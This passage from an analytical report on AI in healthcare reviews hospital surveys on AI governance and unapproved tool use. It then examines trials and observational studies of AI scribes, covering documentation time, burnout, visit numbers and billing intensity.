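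In 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested at least some of their models for accuracy, and 74% had tested at least some for bias. These shares are much higher than Nong's 61% and 44% for the year before, mostly because of how hospitals were counted. Nong and colleagues seem to have counted only hospitals that had tested all or most of their models, since the brief's 2023 shares on that stricter measure were 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. By 2024, those shares had risen to 71% and 57%.

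Each hospital's respondent was usually its chief information officer. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether it had tested them for bias. Hardly any said their hospital had not done these tests. Two-thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI.

In the Wolters Kluwer survey, only 27% of doctors and nurses knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation. Some hospitals may have a policy that their staff haven't seen, and others may have a committee that oversees predictive models but no rules on chatbots. None of these surveys shows how many hospitals have a written policy on generative AI.

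Training is patchy too. In the AMA survey, 27% of doctors had received no AI training from any source, and 11% of the rest had received "a lot". In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians' *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI* reports that 66% of doctors had no access to training in clinical AI tools, and 95% of the GPs in the Uppsala University survey had received no professional training. Philips reports that 70% of clinicians found training "unavailable, limited or inconsistent", a figure that includes both people who had some training and people who had none.

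### Tools the hospital has not approved

Wolters Kluwer also commissioned a survey on AI tools that staff use without permission, often called "shadow AI". In December 2025 a research firm questioned 518 people at US hospitals and health systems, about half of them administrators. According to Wolters Kluwer (2026), 40% had come across an unauthorised tool at work, 17% admitted using one, and one in ten had used one for direct patient care. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 15% of doctors and 19% of administrators admitted using one. Its headline figure is the sum of the 40% and the 17%, which is correct only if nobody belongs to both groups.

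In Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI* (2026), 45% of the care providers who had used an unapproved AI tool said they wanted a faster workflow, which was the most common reason, and 26% were curious or experimenting. A faster workflow most likely meant finishing the same tasks sooner, not changing who does them. Healthcare Dive adds that 27% of providers said the tool worked better than the approved ones or that there was no approved product. These percentages come from very few people, since if 15% of the 256 providers had used such a tool, that is about 38 people, of whom about 17 wanted a faster workflow. Wolters Kluwer also sells an approved alternative, so it has an interest in hospitals taking the use of unapproved tools seriously.

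Other surveys suggest that far more clinicians bring their own tools. In the Philips survey, 64% said they turn to personal AI tools when the ones at work don't meet their needs, ranging from 50% in Germany to 83% in Saudi Arabia. It is easier to agree with that statement than to admit breaking a rule, and many hospitals may have no rule against using personal tools. The hospitalists in Atlanta who used OpenEvidence had been neither permitted nor forbidden to use it, so they might have answered either way if asked whether it was unauthorised.

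### Questions about roles, schedules and pathways

None of these surveys reports answers to a direct question about workflow change, so they can't show how many hospitals have reorganised care around AI. Field studies are better suited to explaining why so few seem to have done so.

The US hospital survey comes closest to measuring workflow change. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* reports that 67% of hospitals with predictive AI used it to help with scheduling, up from 51% a year earlier. But the survey doesn't distinguish between a hospital that uses predictions of missed appointments to double-book a few slots in its old timetable and one that rebuilds the timetable around those predictions.

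Philips asked clinicians about their roles, mostly about how they expected them to change. Nearly all (96%) expected AI to change how they work, and 53% expected a significant shift in their role. About eight in ten said that their role was already becoming more focused on higher-value clinical work or would do so later, so this figure combines changes under way with expected ones. Philips also reports that 71% had seen workflows become more efficient, but a nurse who types less could give that answer even if the steps in her patients' care had not changed.

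The General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors, asked more than 4,600 of them about their working lives. According to its *AI and smarter systems help doctors reclaim time for patients*, more than one in four reported improvements in the past year that had helped them provide good care. AI and better patient information systems were among the most common examples. However, many of these doctors were referring to a new electronic record system in Northern Ireland, so the survey provides less evidence about AI than the title suggests.

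### Time savings, missing answers and benefit to patients

Several surveys ask clinicians how much time AI saves them. The Philips report estimates that 46% of clinicians save at least 132 hours a year on average. Philips calculated this by multiplying the median saving that clinicians reported, three hours a week, by 44 working weeks, which also multiplies any error in their memory of a typical week. The randomised trials of scribes are a better guide because they measure time directly.

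The same report attributes a "global average of 8 more patients per week" to AI. But eight is the median only for clinicians who were seeing more patients, and half of the clinicians said AI had increased their capacity to see patients. If the other half saw no more patients than before, the median for all clinicians would be close to zero.

Clinicians may use the time AI saves for something other than patient care. In the Wolters Kluwer survey, 61% said generative AI was making it possible to spend more time on patient care, but this doesn't show that they did so. GPs in the Nuffield Trust focus groups said they mostly used the time to rest and to work less overtime, while policymakers had hoped for more appointments. In the Philips survey, 23% said other demands quickly took up the saved time.

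Missing answers are a problem for most of these surveys. The AMA gives no response rate, and 350 of its 1,692 participants did not answer the question about use. Just over half of US hospitals replied to the 2024 hospital survey. The analysts gave more weight to replies from types of hospital that responded less often, based on characteristics such as size and region, but they couldn't correct for hospitals that didn't reply because they had no AI to report.

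Surveys count clinicians who consult AI as users whether or not it improves their work, so even a perfect count would not show whether AI helps patients. According to ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), the researchers Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg say that AI studies often assess whether clinicians find a tool helpful but not whether patients benefit. Maw and colleagues argue that the benefit depends on how clinicians use the tool. They cite a randomised trial in which doctors became markedly more accurate at diagnosis after training in when to consult the AI. In another trial they describe, doctors with a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses than doctors without one, although the model alone did better than the doctors.

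## Randomised trials of AI scribes that write visit notes

In randomised trials, AI scribes have saved doctors between no measurable time and about 20 minutes a day. Improvements in burnout scores were more consistent than time savings. The trials were not designed to test whether patients got appointments sooner.

### From the recording to the signed note

With the patient's permission, the doctor starts a recording on a phone, tablet or computer and then holds the visit as usual. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the next steps. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript and tries to label who said what. A language model turns the transcript into a draft note in the required format. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, and is responsible for everything in it.

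Each stage works only with what the previous one produced, so errors carry through. If a doctor feels a swollen gland but doesn't mention it aloud, the draft will leave it out. If the software confuses the speakers, a doctor's question about chest pain can become a patient's complaint of chest pain. Kuhn cites a simulated test of five scribes in which about three-quarters of the errors were omissions. Omissions are hard to catch because the draft reads smoothly and the doctor has to remember what is missing.

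The scribe drafts the visit note, and the doctor checks it instead of writing it. The workflow otherwise stays the same, as the doctor still questions and examines the patient, makes the diagnosis, orders tests, prescribes and answers messages. The registration for a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), republished on the website Syfrah (2025), describes both of the trial's scribes as purely transcriptional, with no advice on clinical decisions.

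### The UCLA trial

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians from 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use Nabla's scribe, or write notes as usual. They chose at random among allocations that gave the three groups similar note-writing times, burnout scores and clinic days per week. According to the trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the team recruited 313 physicians through department-wide emails and referrals from leaders, and 238 of them qualified.

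Veeva's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies* describes a trial that ran from early November 2024 to early January 2025. The team randomised partly because the holidays alone could have changed how long physicians spent on notes. The main outcome was the change in each physician's average time per note from the six months before the trial to its second month.

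Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Time per note fell by 9.5% with Nabla compared with the control group, but the change with DAX was too small to distinguish from zero.

| Change compared with usual care (95% confidence interval) | DAX | Nabla |
|---|---|---|
| Time per note | −1.7% (−9.4 to +5.9) | −9.5% (−17.2 to −1.8) |
| Mini-Z, a survey of burnout and working conditions (10 to 50, higher is better) | +2.83 (+1.28 to +4.37) | +2.69 (+1.14 to +4.23) |
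| Task load (0 to 400, lower is better) | −39.9 (−71.9 to −7.9) | −31.7 (−63.8 to +0.4) |
| Work exhaustion (0 to 4, lower is better) | −0.32 (−0.55 to −0.08) | −0.23 (−0.46 to +0.01) |

In a direct comparison, time per note fell by 7.8% more with Nabla than with DAX. The confidence interval ran from 0.1% to 15.5%, so the trial is only weak evidence that Nabla saves more time.

Wellbeing improved by similar amounts with both scribes. The gain on the Mini-Z was about 7% of the scale's 40-point range. These were secondary outcomes, and Lukac and colleagues say that larger trials at several centres need to confirm the results. The physicians knew whether they had a scribe, which may have affected how they answered questions about stress.

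Physicians rated how often the notes contained clinically significant inaccuracies on a five-point scale, and the ratings averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, or "occasionally". UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* lists missing information and wrong pronouns as the most common errors. The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Physicians could report only the errors they noticed, so the true rate may be higher, especially for omissions.

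### The Wisconsin trial

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a stepped-wedge trial of Abridge's scribe at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system. The 66 participants were 48 physicians and 18 nurse practitioners or physician assistants. All were willing to use the software and averaged at least 20 outpatient visits a week. The trial lasted 24 weeks, and clinicians got access in week 1, 7 or 13, assigned at random, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026). Once they had access, they used the scribe for a median of 71% of notes, much more than the UCLA physicians did.

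The trial had two main outcomes, both measured by questionnaire. The burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.62. *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* (Cheng, 2026) reports that professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, with a p-value of 0.04. That rise was not statistically significant in this trial, because the researchers had split the usual 5% threshold between the two main outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025.

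Afshar and Baumann also report that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. This may be the "20% reduction in burnout" that Rethinking Clinical Trials reports, although the drop is 21 percentage points, or more than a third of the original share. The two percentages match 37 of 66 clinicians and 23 of 65, so they seem to compare the whole group before and after. The 0.44-point fall is therefore better evidence of the scribe's effect.

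Time spent in notes fell by 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, per eight-hour day. Work outside working hours seemed to fall by about 30 minutes a day, but that result depended on extreme values created when the researchers converted everyone's hours to an eight-hour day. Without the top 3% of observations, the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer significant. The reduction in note time depended less on extreme values and was still about 20 minutes without the top 0.5%.

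The team also rated 7,966 notes, which averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Cheng explains that the raters checked the notes against the transcripts. A note could therefore still score full marks if the software misheard a word or the doctor never said a finding aloud.

### A 2026 trial of two scribes

In *Comparing ambient scribes*, Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues (2026) tested two products, labelled A and B, with 160 outpatient clinicians at Duke University. Each clinician was to use both for about a month, in random order. Clinicians spent 3.19 fewer minutes a day in notes with product B than with product A (confidence interval 1.50 to 4.87) and were more satisfied with it. Burnout scores fell with both products, and neither burnout nor after-hours time in the EHR differed meaningfully between them.

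The trial had no group without a scribe, so it made a randomised comparison only between the two products. The fall in burnout is a before-and-after result, and the choice of participants may have inflated it. Dr. Jayne (2026), in *Curbside Consult with Dr. Jayne 3/23/26*, a physician's column on health IT, notes that the researchers enrolled the first 160 clinicians who returned a survey. They offered those who rarely used the scribes more training or the chance to withdraw. The survey results cover 136 people, and if the least satisfied left, the average would look better than it should.

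### Minutes per note and per day

UCLA Health reported the times behind the 9.5%. With Nabla, the average time per note fell by 41 seconds, from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds. In the control group, it fell by 18 seconds without any AI, from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds. The scribe itself therefore saved about 23 seconds per note.

At 23 seconds a note, a doctor who writes 20 notes in a clinic day would save just under 8 minutes, but the uncertainty is large. Notes in the Nabla group would have taken about 4 minutes 11 seconds each if they had sped up only as much as the control group's. The confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 17.2% of that time, which is about 5 to 43 seconds a note, or between 1.5 and 14 minutes a day.

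The Wisconsin trial reported a result of 0.36 hours per day, or 21.6 minutes. Divided across 20 notes, that is about 65 seconds per note.

| Comparison | Seconds saved per note | Minutes saved per day of 20 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nabla and usual care (UCLA) | 23 | 8 |
| DAX and usual care (UCLA) | 4, not significant | 1, not significant |
| Abridge and usual care (Wisconsin) | 65 | 22 |
| Product B and product A (Duke) | 10 | 3 |

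Clinicians used Abridge more often than Nabla, which may explain much of the gap in time saved. If the whole saving came from notes that the scribe drafted, Nabla saved about 78 seconds on each of those notes (23 / 0.295) and Abridge about 92 (65 / 0.71). Frequency of use can't explain all the differences between scribes, though, because the UCLA physicians used DAX slightly more than Nabla and saved no measurable time with it. Using Nabla at every visit also might not save 26 minutes a day, because physicians probably chose the visits where they expected it to help most.

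### Why burnout may fall more than the minutes

The DAX results are the best sign that scribes do more than save time. Physicians with DAX saved no measurable time, but their wellbeing scores improved about as much as those of physicians with Nabla. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, Rebecca Mishuris, senior author of a separate, larger study, says the modest time savings in that study were unlikely to fully explain the fall in burnout.

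One possible reason is that the visit itself becomes less tiring. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. With the scribe, clinicians made eye contact for 77% of the time instead of 70%, and documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3. The total time per patient did not change significantly. The study wasn't randomised, but it did not rely on EHR logs or clinicians' memories.

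In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, doctors said they could pay closer attention to patients' expressions, and could order medicines or referrals during the visit because they no longer had to stop and type. They also said some patients hesitated to share sensitive information while the scribe was on.

Scribes may also give doctors less to remember. A doctor who writes her notes in the evening has to remember the details of many conversations until then. A draft relieves her of that, even if checking it takes as long as writing the note would have. Ten of the Wisconsin clinicians gave interviews after the trial, and the benefits they described included lower mental load and stress.

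The doctors may also have reported feeling better because they expected to. Participants in all three trials knew whether they had a scribe, and many had volunteered to try one. Control-group physicians who wanted a scribe but had to wait may have rated their work more harshly. In the Wisconsin trial, the benefit did not fade over the study period, which is evidence against a brief novelty effect but not against this kind of bias.

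Studies without control groups also report large drops in burnout. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days at six health systems. Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note-taking technology* (2025) reports a drop of 21.2 percentage points after 84 days at Mass General Brigham. However, in *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review that covers 13 studies of scribes, the prediction intervals, which estimate the range of results to expect in a new setting, include the possibility of no effect on burnout.

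If the improvement is real, it may be worth paying for even if the clinic sees no more patients. UCLA Health says burnout affects nearly half of US doctors and contributes to staff shortages and medical errors. Saving 60 doctors 8 minutes each per day frees 8 hours in total, about one doctor's working day, so keeping one doctor who would otherwise have left would preserve as much clinic time. The trials were too short to show whether fewer doctors leave. Nearly all the Wisconsin interviewees said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if UW Health took the scribe away, but interviews with ten willing users are weak evidence about resignations.

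### Why the trials say little about waiting

The trials introduced AI scribes without changing appointment schedules or staffing. A minute saved after each visit isn't long enough to see another patient, so someone has to combine the minutes by shortening appointments or adding one at the end of the clinic. Even the 22 minutes saved in Wisconsin would make room for roughly one more visit a day, and only if the doctor had been writing those notes during clinic hours.

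The trials were also short. The UCLA trial lasted two months and the Wisconsin trial 24 weeks. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), a smaller randomised trial of DAX with 45 clinicians, lasted three months. If a clinic books two months ahead, new slots may not shorten waits until a trial of two or three months is nearly over.

Randomising individual clinicians also causes a problem when colleagues share a waiting list. If clinicians with a scribe take more patients from the list, the control group's patients also wait less, and comparing the two groups would not show the gain. A trial of waiting times would have to randomise whole clinics and measure how long new patients wait for a first appointment. The closest measure in the Wisconsin trial was patient follow-up within two weeks, one of ten secondary outcomes. A rise in that figure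 could mean easier access to appointments or more return visits.

A trial registered on Syfrah will follow clinicians in primary care, oncology and urology for 150 days, and up to 65 of them will use a scribe. It aims to study how scribes affect the delivery of care, but it too randomises individual clinicians.

UW Health changed its staffing after the trial. Afshar and Baumann report that 556 clinicians now have the AI scribe, while the number using virtual scribes, people who write the notes remotely, has dropped from 250 to 35. The change cut costs by $4.4 million. For clinicians who switched from virtual scribes, software now writes the first draft instead of a person. This change in workflow saves the hospital money but doesn't necessarily give patients earlier appointments.

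## Visits and billing after AI scribes were introduced

In the largest observational studies, clinicians with an AI scribe saw about 0.5 to 1.4 more patients a week. Their billing also rose. One draft paper reports an increase of about 20%, though its figures support a smaller one. Part of the rise may come from recording visits at a higher billing level, and insurers have begun to pay less for such visits.

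### Five academic centres

*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) followed 8,581 outpatient clinicians at five US academic centres that introduced AI scribes between June 2023 and August 2025. The study counted 1,809 clinicians as adopters because they had access to a scribe, whether or not they used it. At four of the five centres, adopters had opted in. In a difference-in-differences comparison, adopters spent 16.0 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the EHR overall for every eight hours of scheduled patient time.

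Advisory Board's *AI scribes can save providers time, but are the costs worth it?* (2026) doesn't state that the time savings it reports are per eight scheduled hours, so a reader could mistake them for savings per visit. Adopters had been spending about 2.7 hours on documentation per eight scheduled hours, and saving 16 minutes on each of a dozen visits would add up to more than that, which is impossible. The actual saving was 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours, or about 10% of documentation time, which falls between the results of the UCLA and Wisconsin trials.

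Documentation time fell by more than total EHR time, so clinicians probably spent a few of the saved minutes on other work in the EHR. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest they used them to check notes, answer patients' messages and review test results. Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly. Clinicians may also overestimate how much time they save. The University of California, San Francisco, one of the five centres, reports that 86.5% of physicians in another study there thought the scribe had cut their documentation time, but the measured savings were modest and only weakly related to what physicians perceived.

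Adopters' weekly visits rose by 0.49 relative to non-adopters' (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.81), a gain of 1.7%, or about one extra visit every two weeks. Unadjusted weekly visits fell in both groups, from 28.2 to 26.8 among adopters and from 26.3 to 24.5 among non-adopters, so a manager who looked only at adopters' visit counts might have seen no growth. These unadjusted averages are rough, because the "after" period begins for everyone at a centre when its first clinician adopted a scribe.

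| Adopters | Documentation minutes saved per 8 scheduled hours | Extra visits per week (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care | 26.9 | 0.18 (−0.47 to 0.83) |
| Medical specialties | 12.5 | 0.67 (0.29 to 1.05) |
| Surgical specialties | 7.0 | 0.37 (−0.28 to 1.01) |
| Attending (fully qualified) physicians | 13.3 | 0.24 (−0.09 to 0.57) |
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 27.6 | 1.94 (0.95 to 2.94) |
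| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 1.02 (0.48 to 1.57) |
| Used it less, or use unknown | 9.8 | 0.20 (−0.17 to 0.57) |

Primary care clinicians saved more than twice as much time as medical specialists, but their visits did not clearly increase. Appointment schedules may partly explain this. None of the centres required clinicians to book more patients in return for a scribe, and Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that any extra visits went into free slots or time outside the usual timetable.

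The gain for attending physicians was small and not statistically significant. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and trainee doctors made up 13% of adopters but, by the study's estimates, accounted for more than half of the extra visits.

Rotenstein and colleagues report that only about 32% of adopters used the scribe in at least half of their visits, but they had no usage data for 452 adopters. Among adopters with usage data, the share was about 43%.

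Rotenstein and colleagues also estimate that each adopter brought in an extra $167 a month at Medicare's 2025 rates, or about $2,000 a year. That is about $79 per extra visit, roughly what Medicare pays for a routine one. The extra visits alone could therefore explain the added revenue, although the researchers think higher-level coding may have contributed.

The main weakness is that most adopters chose to have a scribe. The results are most reliable for the first five months after adoption. Three-quarters of the comparison group came from one centre, Mass General Brigham, but the findings were similar when the researchers left out each centre in turn.

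### San Francisco and Chicago

In *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026) studied 1,565 attending physicians at UCSF, 698 of whom adopted a scribe. Adopters had 0.80 more visits a week (0.05 to 1.56), which UCSF reports as a 2.8% increase. They also billed 1.81 more relative value units (RVUs) a week, worth $3,044 a year.

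The gain of 1.81 was in full RVUs, not work RVUs (wRVUs). The researchers converted it to dollars at Medicare's rate for a full RVU, which pays for practice costs and malpractice insurance as well as the physician's work. The gain in wRVUs alone would have been smaller.

Adopters also billed 0.04 more RVUs per visit, worth about $1.30. Across roughly 29 visits a week, that adds up to about 1.2 RVUs, or two-thirds of the weekly gain. The remaining 0.6 RVUs is less than 0.80 extra visits would generate, since a routine visit is worth 1.30 RVUs for the physician's work alone. The per-visit and weekly estimates come from different samples and have wide margins of error, so they can't show how much of the gain came from extra visits rather than higher billing per visit.

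The UCSF result is not fully independent support for the five-centre result, because UCSF supplied 552 of the adopters in the five-centre study and Holmgren worked on both studies.

*Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency* (Pearlman, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compared 125 clinicians at the University of Chicago who volunteered for a three-month pilot with 478 who did not. The study weighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as specialty, experience and earlier documentation time. The volunteers spent 15.9% less time in notes, or 1.8 fewer minutes per appointment.

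In Chicago, the number of appointments rose by an estimated 3.4%, which was not a significant change (confidence interval −3.3% to +10.6%). This result is compatible with the small increases at the other centres or with no increase.

Pearlman and colleagues calculate that a clinician who sees 20 patients in a day would save 48 minutes if each appointment took 2.4 fewer minutes of EHR time. But the volunteers averaged about 105 appointments a month, or 24 a week, because many academic physicians spend part of their time on research or teaching. They would save about an hour a week.

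### An emergency department

Emergency department doctors can't book extra patients. Preiksaitis and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, analysed 10,344 visits to an academic emergency department at Stanford. They included only patients whom one attending physician had treated and documented alone. The doctors decided at each visit whether to use the scribe, and used it in 18.2% of visits.

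With the scribe, doctors spent 72.6 seconds less per patient on documentation during the shift and 9.1 seconds more after it. Preiksaitis and colleagues estimate that the reduction during the shift would add up to about 24 minutes over eight hours for a doctor who saw 20 patients and used the scribe for all of them. At the actual rate of use, the saving would be about 4 minutes.

Doctors tended to use the scribe for younger and less severely ill patients, and 30% of the visits with a scribe were by video, compared with 10% of the others. The researchers adjusted for these differences. They also looked at tasks that a scribe shouldn't affect, such as ordering tests. If the time savings came only from easier cases, those tasks should have been quicker too. They mostly weren't, so the scribe probably did save time.

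The study did not measure how many patients the doctors saw, how long patients stayed or what the hospital billed. Many patients in emergency departments are waiting for a scan, a blood result or a bed, and faster notes would not shorten those waits.

### A draft that reports a 20% gain

Aslim, Hoffmann and Yin (2026) report a much larger effect in *AI Adoption and Productivity in Healthcare*. Physicians' wRVUs rose by "approximately 20 percent" after they gained access to Abridge's scribe. They also had five to six more appointments a month and billed about three more visits a month at the two highest levels of complexity. The study covered 1,868 physicians in an academic network of six hospitals, which gave them access in stages between May 2024 and November 2025. The paper is a draft dated 22 July 2026, and the researchers plan a fuller analysis of the health records.

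Aslim and colleagues report a gain of 35 wRVUs a month and call it 21% of an average of 226.8, but 35 is about 15% of 226.8. A 21% gain would require either an increase of about 48 wRVUs or an average of about 167.

The extra visits don't explain all of the 35 wRVUs either. In the paper, a short, simple visit counts as 1.30 wRVUs and a long, complex one as 2.80. The calculation below uses the assumptions most favourable to the paper.

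| Change per month | wRVUs |
|---|---|
| Six extra visits, all at the higher value (6 × 2.80) | 16.8 |
| Three existing visits moved from the lower value to the higher (3 × 1.50) | 4.5 |
| Most that these changes can explain | 21.3 |
| Reported gain | 35 |
| Unexplained | 13.7 |

If the extra visits were more typical, at about 1.9 wRVUs each, and the three complex visits moved up by only one level, the total would be lower, at about 12 wRVUs. By these two calculations, the changes in visits that Aslim and colleagues describe would raise wRVUs by 5% to 9%.

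The rest could come from work that the visit counts leave out, such as procedures and care on hospital wards. New patients' visits can also be worth more than 2.80 wRVUs. But it isn't obvious why note-writing software would lead to more procedures, unless the extra appointments led to them. The estimates for visits, complexity and wRVUs also have separate margins of error, so they need not add up exactly.

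The physicians' use of the scribe also raises doubts about the gain. They averaged 29 AI-generated notes a month, so a gain of 35 wRVUs would mean about 1.2 extra wRVUs per note, almost the value of a routine visit. They also kept only 29% of the notes, although some may have copied parts of a draft into the chart by hand. The gain would be easier to explain at the nearly 80 notes a month that physicians were generating after a year, but Aslim and colleagues say it appeared within the first few months, when use was much lower.

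The study's design has several strengths. It covers a whole network instead of a group of volunteers, physicians did not know in advance exactly when they would get access, and the wRVUs of physicians who gained access earlier and later moved similarly before they got access. But Aslim and colleagues don't say that the order was random, so the timing of access may have coincided with other changes at the same clinics. They thank Abridge for administrative support.

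### Why the estimates differ

| Study | Clinicians with a scribe | Extra visits per week | Extra billing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five US centres | 1,809 | 0.49 | $167 a month |
| UCSF | 698 | 0.80 | 1.81 RVUs a week |
| Chicago | 125 | No significant change | Not measured |
| Six-hospital network (draft) | 1,868 | 1.2 to 1.4 | About 8 wRVUs a week |

The estimates for visits are fairly close. Five to six appointments a month is 1.2 to 1.4 a week, not far above the 1.02 for frequent users at the five centres. The billing estimates differ much more, and the gap is wider than it looks because UCSF's figure of 1.81 includes more than the physician's work.

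Volunteering doesn't seem to explain the gap. Doctors who plan to expand their practices may be more likely to volunteer for a scribe, and their visits would have risen without one. This would inflate the results from UCSF and the five centres, where most adopters chose to take part. In the six-hospital network, nearly all physicians eventually used the scribe. If volunteering explained the gap, the network should have had the smallest effect, but it had the largest.

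Frequent use doesn't explain it either, because the physicians in the network averaged fewer than two AI notes per working day. At the five centres, clinicians who used the scribe in at least half of their visits gained about five times as many visits as the rest, although the busiest clinicians may also have had the most reason to use the scribe.

Longer follow-up may explain a little of the difference between the studies' results. RVUs at UCSF increased over time after adoption, and Aslim and colleagues followed physicians for a year, while the best evidence from the five centres covers five months. However, the gain in the network appeared early.

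The network is also a single organisation. If it hired staff, opened clinics or trained doctors in billing as each group started using the scribe, the scribe's estimated effect would include the effects of those changes. Studying several centres reduces this risk because they are unlikely to make the same changes at the same time.

Finally, the network's physicians may have been coding visits at too low a level before they had the scribe, which would leave more room for their billing to rise. But office-visit coding can't explain the gap, because by the paper's figures three more high-level visits a month are worth at most 4.5 wRVUs. Until the fuller analysis appears, the smaller estimates from the other centres are a safer guide.

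### How a fuller note can raise the bill

American doctors bill most office visits at one of five levels. Suppose a doctor sees a patient about high blood pressure, also reviews his diabetes, and renews his prescriptions for both. If her note includes only the blood pressure, it might support a level 3 bill, worth 1.3 wRVUs. If a scribe records both conditions, the note might support a level 4 bill for the same care, worth about 1.9 wRVUs.

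Clinicians may have been billing too little before they used AI scribes. According to Advisory Board, Bobby DuPre, a medical information officer at the health system FMOL Health, says burnt-out clinicians often write only the minimum needed for a bill, usually at level 3. If so, the scribe lets them charge for work they were already doing.

The other interpretation is that insurers and patients now pay more for the same care. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that AI scribes and coding tools could increase health spending by recording more diagnoses and services, with insurers, employers, patients or taxpayers bearing the cost.

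Both readings can be true of the same visit, as in the diabetes example. The bill would be wrong only if the note overstated what the doctor did, for instance if the software listed the diabetes as a condition she had treated when she had only mentioned it in passing.

Aslim and colleagues argue that the shift to more complex visits reflects care that physicians actually delivered, "rather than an increase in coding intensity". But they also suggest that physicians may now be billing correctly for visits they used to underbill, which would be an increase in coding intensity even if every new code is accurate.

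### The evidence on coding

Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* examines insurance claims from six large health systems that had publicly announced their use of AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at level 4 or 5 rose in all six. The increase was 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and about 13 to 20 points for new patients. In one system, the share for new patients rose from 60.5% to 80.0%.

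These figures can't show that scribes caused the rise, because the analysis has no comparison group and starts years before scribes were common. Billing rules also changed in 2021, when the level of a visit came to depend more on the complexity of the doctor's decisions or the total time, and less on the recorded history and examination. The trend extends well beyond the six systems. Trilliant Health's earlier analysis, *Changes in Coding Intensity Suggest How Upcoding Is Happening Across Outpatient Settings*, found that the share of level 4 visits among established patients in physicians' offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. It also describes especially large increases in emergency departments for common complaints such as coughs and rashes.

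The 2021 rules may not fully explain the rise in high-level billing, since it continued at the six systems between 2021 and 2024. Among established patients, high-level billing rose most in a category that includes check-ups and screening, from 46.6% to 62.9%. That increase seems unlikely to be due to sicker patients.

Trilliant Health concludes that fraud is unlikely because it would require a conspiracy among unrelated health systems or their software suppliers. However, costs could rise without fraud or conspiracy, because every system has the same reason to bill for all it can document. Trilliant Health says the causes are "not clearly understood".

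*What better documentation reveals about E/M coding*, published by the scribe vendor Nabla, offers a more direct comparison. During an eight-week pilot at University of Toledo Health, level 4 visits rose from 41% to 45% of established-patient visits, and level 5 visits rose from 3% to 5%. The scribe did not suggest billing codes. Eight weeks is too short for patients to have become much sicker, but there was no control group, and a company is likely to publicise its best results. If all the other visits were at level 3, the shift would raise wRVUs per visit by about 3%.

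The UCSF study is better evidence because it has a comparison group and adjusts for patients' other illnesses. It found an increase of 0.04 RVUs per visit, which suggests that billing per visit rises slightly. Holmgren and colleagues say further research must establish whether the extra RVUs reflect more services, more accurate coding or inflated bills.

People in the industry sound more certain. Caroline Pearson, executive director of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, said that investors, insurers and health care providers all agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity. According to Advisory Board, she recalled them calling this "quite clear". They can see their own billing data, but Pearson gives no figures.

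Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, describe how sellers of scribes have shifted their advertising from saving doctors time to increasing revenue. They cite Abridge's claim that wRVUs rose by 11% at Riverside Health in Virginia. HLTH (2026) mentions a company that promises about $13,000 a year in recovered revenue per clinician. That is more than four times the UCSF estimate and more than six times the estimate from the five centres.

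Independent auditors could settle whether the new codes are right by listening to recordings of visits, deciding what level each one deserved, and comparing their decisions with the bills. To find out whether doctors used to bill too little, they would also need recordings from before the doctors had a scribe. Scribes create a digital record, which Trilliant Health argues should make such checks easy, but Abridge kept recordings and transcripts for only 30 days in the network that Aslim and colleagues studied, so auditors there would have to work quickly.

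### How insurers are responding

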